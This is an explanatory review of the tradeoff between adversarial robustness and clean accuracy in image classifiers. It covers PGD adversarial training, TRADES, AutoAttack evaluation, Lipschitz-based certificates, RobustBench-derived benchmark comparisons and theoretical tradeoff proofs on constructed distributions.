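# Whether adversarial robustness must cost test accuracy, and the role of local Lipschitzness

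## Robust accuracy, adversarial training and local Lipschitzness defined

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input to fool it. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way to label images mostly lack it. An adversary who can compute how a network's output depends on each pixel can usually find a change too faint for a person to notice that makes the network switch from the right label to a wrong one, with high confidence both times. Some training methods give substantial protection, but the networks they produce tend to label unaltered images less accurately. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a network that labelled 95.2% of unaltered test photographs correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after robust training.

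Researchers disagree about whether robustness has to reduce accuracy in this way. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the two goals can conflict fundamentally, and that the loss of accuracy may be inevitable whatever the training method. They constructed a data distribution on which every highly accurate classifier is easy to fool, even one trained on unlimited data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the conflict is not inherent for real image datasets. They found that benchmark images of different classes are further apart than the usual adversary can reach, a property they call r-separation. They proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on such data, and attributed the loss of accuracy to current training methods.

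### Small changes and how to measure them

If a classifier labels an image x correctly, an adversarial example is a second image x′, close to x, that gets a different label. The change from x to x′ is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and a norm measures its size as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest entry in the list, ignoring signs. The ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. All images within distance ε of x make up the perturbation ball around x, and ε is the perturbation radius.

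The most common setting in this literature is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files store each red, green or blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 8/255 therefore lets the adversary independently raise or lower every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 levels. For example, the adversary can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128.

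The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms permit quite different changes, so a robustness figure means very little without its norm and radius. CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels per image, or 3,072 colour values. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 that researchers often use on the same images. But that ball lets an adversary change a single value by 127/255 if the others stay fixed.

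Neither ball includes every change a person would consider small. Slight rotations, for example, usually fall outside both, and they can also fool classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues say the right choice of perturbations depends on the domain.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy, also called test accuracy or standard accuracy, is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly under every change the adversary may make, so an input counts as an error if any change within the ball causes a wrong label. Yang and colleagues call robust accuracy under a data distribution "astuteness", because they reserve "robust" for a classifier whose answer stays the same across the ball, whether or not that answer is correct. For example, a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is robust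 in their sense, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, because a tenth of the test images are cats.

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the adversary can leave an input unchanged. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) expresses this in terms of error, where robust error equals natural error plus the share of inputs that are classified correctly but lie within ε of the classifier's decision boundary.

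This inequality does not imply a tradeoff. It compares two scores of the same classifier, and a classifier scoring 95% on both would satisfy it. A tradeoff is a relationship across classifiers, in which, beyond some point, any classifier with higher robust accuracy must have lower clean accuracy.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make a loss small on average over the training images, where the loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, replaces each image by the worst version of it inside the perturbation ball:

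min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here y is the correct label, δ is the change to the image and f_θ is the network. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produced.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the standard method is a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ ball it runs as follows:

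1. Start from a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, holding the weights fixed. Its sign at each value gives the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every value one fixed step in that direction.
4. Project back into the ball: if a value has moved more than ε from where it began, reset it to the edge.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

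For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. One ordinary training step on the perturbed images then updates the weights, and the search starts again for the next batch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as normal training.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point, because the loss can have many separate peaks inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. When they trained at large radii with a weaker search, a single large gradient step, the networks overfitted to that kind of perturbation and had no robustness against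 PGD.

The other training objective that recurs in this debate is TRADES, from Zhang and colleagues:

loss(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images without using the correct label, so it penalises any change of output within the ball, even where the clean prediction was wrong. Zhang and colleagues write the second term's weight as 1/λ, while later papers mostly call it β. In practice the comparison is usually a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). PGD does the inner search here too, but it has to start from a slightly noisy copy of x, because at x itself the two outputs agree and the gradient is zero.

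The weight β adjusts the balance between clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 at ten settings of β and attacked each result with 20 steps of PGD. At β = 0.1, clean accuracy was 91.3% and accuracy under attack was 26.5%. At β = 1 the figures were 87.0% and 44.7%, and at β = 5 they were 81.7% and 50.6%. This looks like a tradeoff, but the results cover only networks trained with one loss function and one architecture, and other networks may achieve a better combination of the two accuracies.

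### Why accuracy under attack is an upper bound

Robust accuracy counts an input as correct only if no allowed change makes the network misclassify it. A failed attack shows only that one search did not find such a change, and stronger searches find more. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 45.8%.

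PGD can also fail badly without any outward sign. If a network's scores are so large that it gives almost all its probability to one class, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, leaving PGD with no direction to search in. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that one published defence had 79.7% accuracy against an improved PGD on the usual loss, but only 40.2% against a broader set of attacks. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no decision, made ordinary PGD much more effective.

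Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed battery of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the battery on 49 published models and, for all but one, got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models, and one model fell from 64% to zero.

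AutoAttack was proposed as a minimum test for new defences and has become a common benchmark. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 models by 2022 and lists each model's AutoAttack accuracy beside its best known accuracy. It lists both because specialised attacks can reduce accuracy further than AutoAttack does.

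A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof, and certified robust accuracy provides one. It is the share of test inputs for which someone has proved that no allowed change makes the network misclassify them. One network in Croce and Hein's collection, trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, had a certified robust accuracy of 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures.

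### Lipschitz constants and margins

Proofs of this kind often rest on how fast a network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves by more than L times the distance its input moves. The global constant must hold for every pair of inputs. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that, for a differentiable function with a single output, the smallest valid constant is the largest size its gradient reaches anywhere. They also explain that multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound for the whole network. This bound can be very loose. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, even if the network's smallest valid constant is much lower.

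A local Lipschitz constant covers only inputs within a given radius of one data point. For example, a function of one variable might equal 0 up to 0.49, rise in a straight line to 1 at 0.51 and stay there. Its global constant is 50, but its local constant within 0.1 of the point 0.2 is 0. A good robust classifier should have roughly this shape, flat around the data and steep only in the gaps between classes, so its global constant mostly measures steepness where there are no images.

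The margin m at an input is the score for the correct class minus the highest other score. Suppose each score changes by at most L times the input change, and the adversary moves the input by a distance d. The correct score can fall by at most Ld and a rival can rise by at most Ld, so the gap that remains is at least

m − 2Ld.

This stays positive, so the prediction cannot change, as long as d is less than m/(2L). With a margin of 2 and a constant of 10, the safe radius is 2/(2 × 10) = 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. With a constant of 40, the radius is only 0.025, which is less than 8/255. If L is a local constant, the guarantee extends only as far as the ball around the input throughout which L holds.

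Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved the first guarantee of this kind for individual inputs, which divides the margin by the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extended the result to networks with ReLU units, a common building block whose output has no derivative at one point.

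The guarantee depends only on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying every score by ten makes both ten times larger without changing any decision. A constant function has the smallest possible Lipschitz constant, zero, but is useless because its margins are the same for every image. A large L removes the guarantee but does not prove that an adversarial example exists, since the scores might change fastest in a direction that favours the correct class.

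TRADES penalizes output changes within the ball, which pushes the network towards a small local Lipschitz constant around the training images. Yang and colleagues measure how well training methods achieve this using an empirical Lipschitz constant. For each image, they run a ten-step gradient search for the largest ratio of output change to input change inside the ball, then average the results. Because the search can miss the maximum and the average can hide bad cases, this measure is useful for comparing networks but cannot certify any of them.

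### Existence, learnability and present methods

The claim that robustness reduces accuracy can mean that no classifier has both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on the given data. Whether this is true depends on the data and the perturbation radius, not on the training method. Tsipras and colleagues proved it for a distribution they constructed, where even the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on unperturbed data, is easy to fool. Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier with both does exist when the data is separated. Both proofs can be right, which leaves the dispute over which kind of data photographs resemble.

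The phrase can also mean that a suitable classifier exists but nobody could find it with the training data or computing power available. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that constructed one problem in which robustness takes more samples than plain accuracy, and another in which finding a robust and accurate classifier takes far more computation than finding an accurate one.

It can also mean that the data and computing power are sufficient, but adversarial training, TRADES and related methods fail to find a classifier that some other procedure would find. Yang and colleagues favour this reading. These methods are still standard. In *Does Order Matter*, More, Das and colleagues (2026) describe adversarial training as the most widely used defence, and list as a persistent challenge that networks can be robust on their training images but much less robust on new ones.

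A fall in clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% is expected under any of these readings. An existence proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not whether anyone could learn it from 50,000 training photographs, so the case against current methods also needs evidence from training experiments.

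## How much test accuracy robust models lose on benchmarks

The clean accuracy a network loses in robust training depends on the dataset and on how large a change the adversary may make. Tsipras and colleagues measured both effects in 2018 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. They created Restricted ImageNet because adversarial training is slow and difficult on the full ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept some groups of similar classes and merged each group into one broad class, such as dog, bird or insect.

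On each dataset, they trained one network normally and others adversarially at increasing radii. With the full training set, clean accuracy fell on all three datasets as the training radius increased. The table gives their ℓ∞ results for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack in the last column has the same radius as the one used in training.

| Dataset | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
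|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none (ordinary training) | 99.3% | – |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.4% | 95.1% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.0% | 92.9% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.4% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | none (ordinary training) | 92.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the loss in test accuracy slightly more than doubled each time the radius doubled, from 2.6 percentage points to 5.7 and then 12.6. In return, the networks became much more robust than the normally trained one, which had 1% accuracy under attack at a radius of 2/255 and 0% at 8/255. In the ℓ2 results, the loss also grew with the radius, from 0.4 points at 0.08 to 16.5 points at 1.25.

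These losses also depend on the network and the mix of training images. A wider network trained by Mądry and colleagues at the same radius of 8/255 lost only 7.9 points on CIFAR-10. When Tsipras and colleagues left half of each batch unmodified, clean accuracy at 8/255 rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, but accuracy under attack fell from 41.9% to 37.6%. The weight β in TRADES controls much the same tradeoff.

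### Eighteen ImageNet models without robust training

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) looked for a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness in 18 well-known ImageNet classifiers that were not trained to be robust. The models ranged from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017), with clean accuracies between 41.5% and 82.7%.

Their strongest attacks fooled these networks almost every time, so success rates could not separate one network from another. Instead they measured how large a change the attack needed. They drew 1,000 test images, left out those that a network already misclassified, picked a random wrong label for each of the others and searched for the smallest change that produced it. For ℓ∞ changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they fitted this relationship:

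average change needed = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(classification error)

The formula gives a change of about 0.038 for AlexNet, which misclassifies 43.1% of images, and about 0.011 for NASNet, which misclassifies 17.3%. Halving the error reduces the change needed by 0.029 × ln 2, or about 0.02. Su and colleagues concluded that designers had sacrificed robustness in pursuit of accuracy.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because it uses only six of the 18 models. Those six lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other model beats any of them on both accuracy and robustness, so robustness must fall among them as accuracy rises. MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network off the frontier, has about the same accuracy as AlexNet (59.1% against 56.9%) but was among the easiest to fool.

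The comparison is also confounded, because the 18 models differ in architecture, size, input resolution and training procedure as well as in accuracy, and any of these could affect how easily an attack succeeds. Su and colleagues found that architecture mattered more than size. Within some families, accuracy and robustness rose together. Deeper ResNets were slightly harder to fool with ℓ∞ changes, and their clean accuracy rose from 75.6% with 50 layers to 77.8% with 152. Su and colleagues did rule out one confounder, the different sets of images that each model got right, by showing that the trend held on 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly.

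Measuring how much robust training lowers test accuracy requires comparing two networks that differ, as far as possible, only in how they were trained. Tsipras and colleagues make such a comparison on CIFAR-10, but for only a few networks.

### VanillaBench

Robustness papers usually report a model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack, but rarely the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained ("vanilla") counterpart, so readers cannot tell how much clean accuracy the robust model lost. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of all 186 robust models then listed on RobustBench with that of vanilla counterparts.

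The robust models and their AutoAttack results come from the RobustBench leaderboard. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, the organisers accept only certain kinds of model, to exclude defences that merely block standard attacks, and welcome stronger attacks designed for particular entries.

For each robust model, Bunzel calculated

Δ_clean = clean accuracy of the robust model − clean accuracy of an ordinary model,

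so a negative value is a loss. The result depends heavily on which ordinary model serves as the reference. One reference was the best accuracy listed for each dataset on Papers with Code, a site that collected published results: 99.50% for CIFAR-10, 96.08% for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 91.00% for ImageNet. Against this reference, a robust model loses points for having an older or smaller architecture as well as for its robust training.

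Bunzel therefore also matched each robust model by hand with an ordinary model of the same architecture, taking the ordinary models' accuracies from public model collections and the original architecture papers. Only 90 of the 184 matches were exact. The other 94 used a related architecture because Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact one.

| Dataset and radius | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean AutoAttack accuracy | Mean Δ_clean, best ordinary model | Mean Δ_clean, matched architecture | Mean Δ_clean, exact matches only |
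|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

Comparing robust and standard models with the same architecture removes between a third and just over half of the apparent accuracy loss. The remaining loss is still large, about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at the ℓ∞ radii.

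The proxies are the weakest part of this analysis. For example, many of the most robust models use WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers and 16 times the basic width. Bunzel's proxy for it is WideResNet-40-8, which is shallower and half as wide, and has an ordinary accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-10. Even WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0%, so a normally trained WideResNet-70-16 would probably do better than the proxy. The analysis therefore probably understates the loss for these models.

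On CIFAR-100, by contrast, Bunzel seems to overstate the loss, putting the most robust model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, exactly the figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the calculation apparently used a baseline for the wrong dataset. The average over exact matches, −14.0 points, avoids this problem but includes only ten models.

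Exact matches have limitations too. For ImageNet, Bunzel chose accuracies from the original training recipes over those from later, improved ones. A recent robust model may therefore have been trained with better techniques than its ordinary counterpart, which would hide part of the accuracy loss. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models also used training data beyond the standard set, while the WideResNet baselines did not.

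Bunzel lists several further threats to validity:

- The ordinary accuracies come from different publications, with different training recipes and test procedures.
- Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning models and datasets, has trimmed the Papers with Code lists. Only 20 to 22 ordinary models remain for each CIFAR dataset, so adding or removing one can shift the reference values.
- The label that separates models with and without extra data is unreliable, because people disagree about whether some kinds of pretraining count.
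- AutoAttack is the only measure of robustness, and results could differ for corrupted images or other kinds of change.

A few robust models were slightly more accurate than their matched baselines, by at most 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 perturbations and 0.39 on ImageNet. Neither margin is good evidence of robustness without a loss of accuracy. The CIFAR-10 figure relies on a proxy baseline, and every robust model on that track with an exactly matched baseline lost at least 0.84 points. The ImageNet figure depends on the older training recipes.

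### The leading robust models

Averages over the whole leaderboard include old and weak entries, such as a robust CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of only about 45%. The most robust models have considerably higher clean accuracy. The table shows the leader for each dataset and norm, as Bunzel recorded in July 2026. All four leaders use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after robust training.

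| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The ImageNet radius is half the CIFAR radius, so the ImageNet result does not mean robustness is easier to achieve there than on CIFAR-100. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so these figures may not reflect later progress.

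On CIFAR-10, the current leading robust model is 6.3 points more accurate on clean images than the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, and about 29 points more accurate under attack at the same ℓ∞ radius. These gains come partly from a much larger network and extra training data. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024.

A more ordinary training run still gives results close to those of 2017. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) took a vision transformer, a newer type of network, that had been pretrained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, and trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It reached 85.0% clean accuracy and 43.6% accuracy against 20-step PGD. They describe the loss of clean accuracy as a longstanding problem of adversarial training, along with the memory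 and time it requires.

The leaders in the table are ranked by AutoAttack accuracy alone, so they are not necessarily the robust models that lose the least clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, a hybrid of a robust classifier and an ordinary one, has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 robust models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, at about 95.2%. That is still 4.3 points below the best ordinary model.

### Cases where clean accuracy does not fall

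On MNIST, robust models lose almost no test accuracy over a wide range of radii. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training at 0.1, more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 radius, gave slightly higher clean accuracy than ordinary training. At 0.3 it lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points, but leaving half of each batch unmodified avoided most of that loss. This raised clean accuracy from 97.4% to 99.2% and lowered accuracy under attack by only 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 4.4 points.

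MNIST is an unusually easy case because its images are mostly pure black and pure white. If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, a classifier could round each value to the nearer one and undo any change smaller than 0.5. Photographs carry information in intermediate shades, so a network that discards small differences loses more information.

Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy when labelled images are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet and found this benefit with small subsets, most clearly on MNIST. They explain that adversarial training acts as a form of data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training images. Each perturbed image keeps its correct label, so the network learns to ignore changes that should not matter.

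The benefit of adversarial training shrank as Tsipras and colleagues added training images, and eventually the adversarially trained networks had lower test accuracy than the ordinary ones. They connect this reversal to their theorem, which holds even with unlimited data. But their curves stop at the full size of each training set, so the curves cannot show whether the accuracy gap would keep growing, level off or shrink with ten or a hundred times as many images.

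A gain on a large dataset came from Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. Their method, AdvProp, trains on clean and adversarial images together, but handles them differently at one kind of layer. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature using its mean and variance over the current batch of images. Xie and colleagues suspected that clean and adversarial images produce different means and variances, so that shared values suit neither. AdvProp therefore keeps two sets of normalisation layers:

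1. Attack the network as it behaves with the auxiliary set, to turn a batch of clean images into adversarial ones.
2. Pass the clean batch through the main set and the adversarial batch through the auxiliary set, with all other layers shared.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights.
4. After training, discard the auxiliary set and classify with the main one.

On ImageNet, a normally trained ResNet-50 had 76.7% clean accuracy. Training on AdvProp's mixture of clean and adversarial images, but with shared normalisation layers, reduced this to 73.5%, while AdvProp itself raised it to 77.1%. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that a re-implementation of AdvProp gained 0.8 points on ResNet-50, twice the original gain. AdvProp also raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, which Xie and colleagues describe as the previous best ImageNet model, from 84.5% to 85.2%.

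EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.1% even with shared normalisation layers, so separate normalisation does not account for all of this. Xie and colleagues attribute the result to a strong network and a weak attack. Their radius was 4/255, while earlier studies that had found losses on ImageNet used 16/255. Network size also mattered. With AdvProp, the smallest EfficientNet had 77.6% accuracy at a radius of 1/255 but 77.1% at 4/255, slightly below its accuracy with ordinary training.

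AdvProp is not a counterexample to the tradeoff, because it was not designed to produce a robust classifier. Xie and colleagues tested their networks on corrupted, stylised and unusually difficult photographs, where the gains were larger than on ordinary images, but they did not test them against an adversary. The finished network uses the normalisation layers trained only on clean images. When they switched to the auxiliary layers, clean accuracy fell by 3.4 points in the smallest network and 1.9 in the largest. Still, their results are evidence against explaining the loss by saying that learning from adversarial images inevitably damages the features a network needs for clean ones.

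### Why a measured loss is not a necessary loss

A benchmark result can show that a combination of clean and robust accuracy is achievable, to the extent that the attacks used to test it can be trusted. It can therefore lower the estimate of how much accuracy a robust model has to lose. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy and reached about 46% robust accuracy. The current leader has 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and is only 2.4 points below an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on clean images, so most of the earlier loss was unnecessary for 46% robust accuracy.

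Benchmarks cannot establish how much test accuracy a robust model must lose. Even if every known robust model loses accuracy, the loss could come from the training methods rather than the data, and testing more models trained in similar ways would not settle which. Proving a minimum loss requires an argument that starts from the distribution of the data and covers every possible classifier.

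## Proofs that some data force a choice between accuracy and robustness

Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2018 that some data force a choice between accuracy and robustness, and other researchers have since proved similar results for other distributions. Each proof depends on some property of its data, so it applies to photographs only if they have that property too.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

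In the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of d + 1 numbers:

- The first number, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- The other d numbers are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, 0.03y, but a standard deviation of only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for x₁.

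Now suppose an ℓ∞ adversary can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, giving it the distribution it would have under the opposite label. The average now has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time, although each change is small compared with the standard deviation of 1. Since x₁ is either −1 or +1, a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only x₁ therefore has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

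The theorem extends this to all classifiers. If ε is at least 2η, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

pδ / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95, this bound equals 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

Let A be the classifier's clean error rate on inputs where x₁ matches the label, and B its clean error rate where x₁ does not match. Its overall clean error is then pA + (1 − p)B, which is at most δ. After the adversary reverses the weak features, an input with label +1 and a matching x₁ looks exactly like a clean input with label −1 and a mismatched x₁. The correct answer for the attacked input, +1, is an error on the clean one. Averaged over both labels, the classifier's accuracy on attacked inputs is therefore B when x₁ matches and A when it does not, so its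 overall accuracy under this attack is pB + (1 − p)A. Because p is at least one half, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

The conflict requires x₁ to be unreliable, because if p were 1, x₁ alone would give 100% clean and robust accuracy. It also requires an adversary strong enough to reverse the weak features completely.

Even on this data, giving up only about five points of clean accuracy raises robust accuracy from almost nothing to 95%. Image networks have far lower robust accuracy than clean accuracy, even after adversarial training. The distribution does not reproduce that gap, because its best robust classifier is equally accurate on clean and attacked inputs.

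A second theorem by Tsipras and colleagues considers training a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, with unlimited data from this distribution and η of at least 4/√d. Minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, as long as p is at most 0.975. Minimising the adversarial loss makes the classifier ignore the weak features, and both accuracies equal p.

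They looked for the same pattern in real images by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training at a radius of 0.2 put none on pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. These results suggest that images contain weak features an adversary can reverse, but they cover only linear classifiers on one easy task.

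### Classes that touch

Zhang and colleagues' example has no label noise. It uses their split of robust error into natural error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

Zhang and colleagues took numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 as inputs, cut this range into intervals of length ε, and labelled the intervals alternately negative and positive. With ε = 0.1, for example, numbers from 0 to 0.1 are negative and those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive. They compared the Bayes classifier, which follows the labels exactly, with a constant classifier that always predicts "positive".

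| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always positive | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The Bayes classifier has zero robust accuracy because every point is within 0.1 of an interval of the other class. No perturbation can change the constant classifier's prediction, and its robust error is 50%, which Zhang and colleagues give as the lowest possible.

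This depends on the radius being as large as the intervals. If the intervals stay 0.1 long but the radius falls to 0.01, a perturbation can move a point into a neighboring interval only if the point is within 0.01 of one of the nine internal boundaries. The Bayes classifier's robust error is then 18%, well below the constant classifier's 50%.

In this example, moving an input from 0.095 to 0.105 changes its correct label from negative to positive. Answering "positive" still counts as an error under the definition of robust error, which uses the original input's label. No perfectly accurate classifier can be robust when the adversary can turn an input into one that truly belongs to another class. Changing a photograph of a cat by 8 levels per colour value does not normally turn it into a photograph of a dog, so this conflict need not arise for such photographs.

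### Gaussian classes and unlimited data

In many theoretical models, each class follows a Gaussian distribution, meaning a multidimensional normal distribution. Such classes always overlap, but overlap alone does not force a tradeoff. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derived the most robust classifiers for two and three Gaussian classes. They found that for ℓ2 changes and equally common classes, the classifier with the best clean accuracy also has the best robust accuracy. When one class is more common, no classifier has both, and changing the training method, computing power, amount of data or set of classifiers cannot remove the tradeoff.

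A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose two classes have means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1, and 80% of inputs belong to the negative class. The best rule for clean accuracy classifies inputs as positive above a threshold of 0.69, which is closer to the mean of the rarer class. An adversary with a radius of 0.5 can move every input half a unit towards the other class. For a threshold rule, this has the same effect as moving the class means to −0.5 and +0.5. An input's position is then weaker evidence of its class, so the higher frequency of negative inputs should count for more. The best threshold against the adversary is 1.39.

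Moving the threshold from 0.69 to 1.39 lowers clean accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3% and raises robust accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4%. If both classes were equally common, the best threshold would be 0 with or without the adversary. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so the simplest form of this mechanism cannot explain the accuracy loss there.

A third class can create a conflict even when the classes are nearly balanced. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three classes in a row, with 35% of the inputs in each outer class and 30% in the middle one. The Bayes classifier assigns an interval around the centre to the middle class. That class has a neighbour on each side, so an adversary can push its members across either boundary. In their example, a classifier that never predicts the middle class has higher robust accuracy than the Bayes classifier. They also found that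 a small change in the problem, such as in the radius, can abruptly change the best robust classifier.

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard et al., 2020) studies the conflict when the target is a number instead of a class. A simple case shows how noise can cause it. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1, plus noise, and the predictor is also a weighted sum of the inputs. An ℓ2 adversary can change the prediction by up to ε times the length of the predictor's weight vector, so smaller weights limit this change.

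Shrinking the weights by a small fraction t below their true values increases the squared error on clean data in proportion to t², but reduces the adversary's damage in proportion to t. For small t the reduction is larger than the increase, so the most robust linear predictor has weights too small for the best clean accuracy. But without noise, and with a perturbation radius below about 0.8, the true weights give both the best clean accuracy and the best robustness.

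### A loss that unlimited data does not remove

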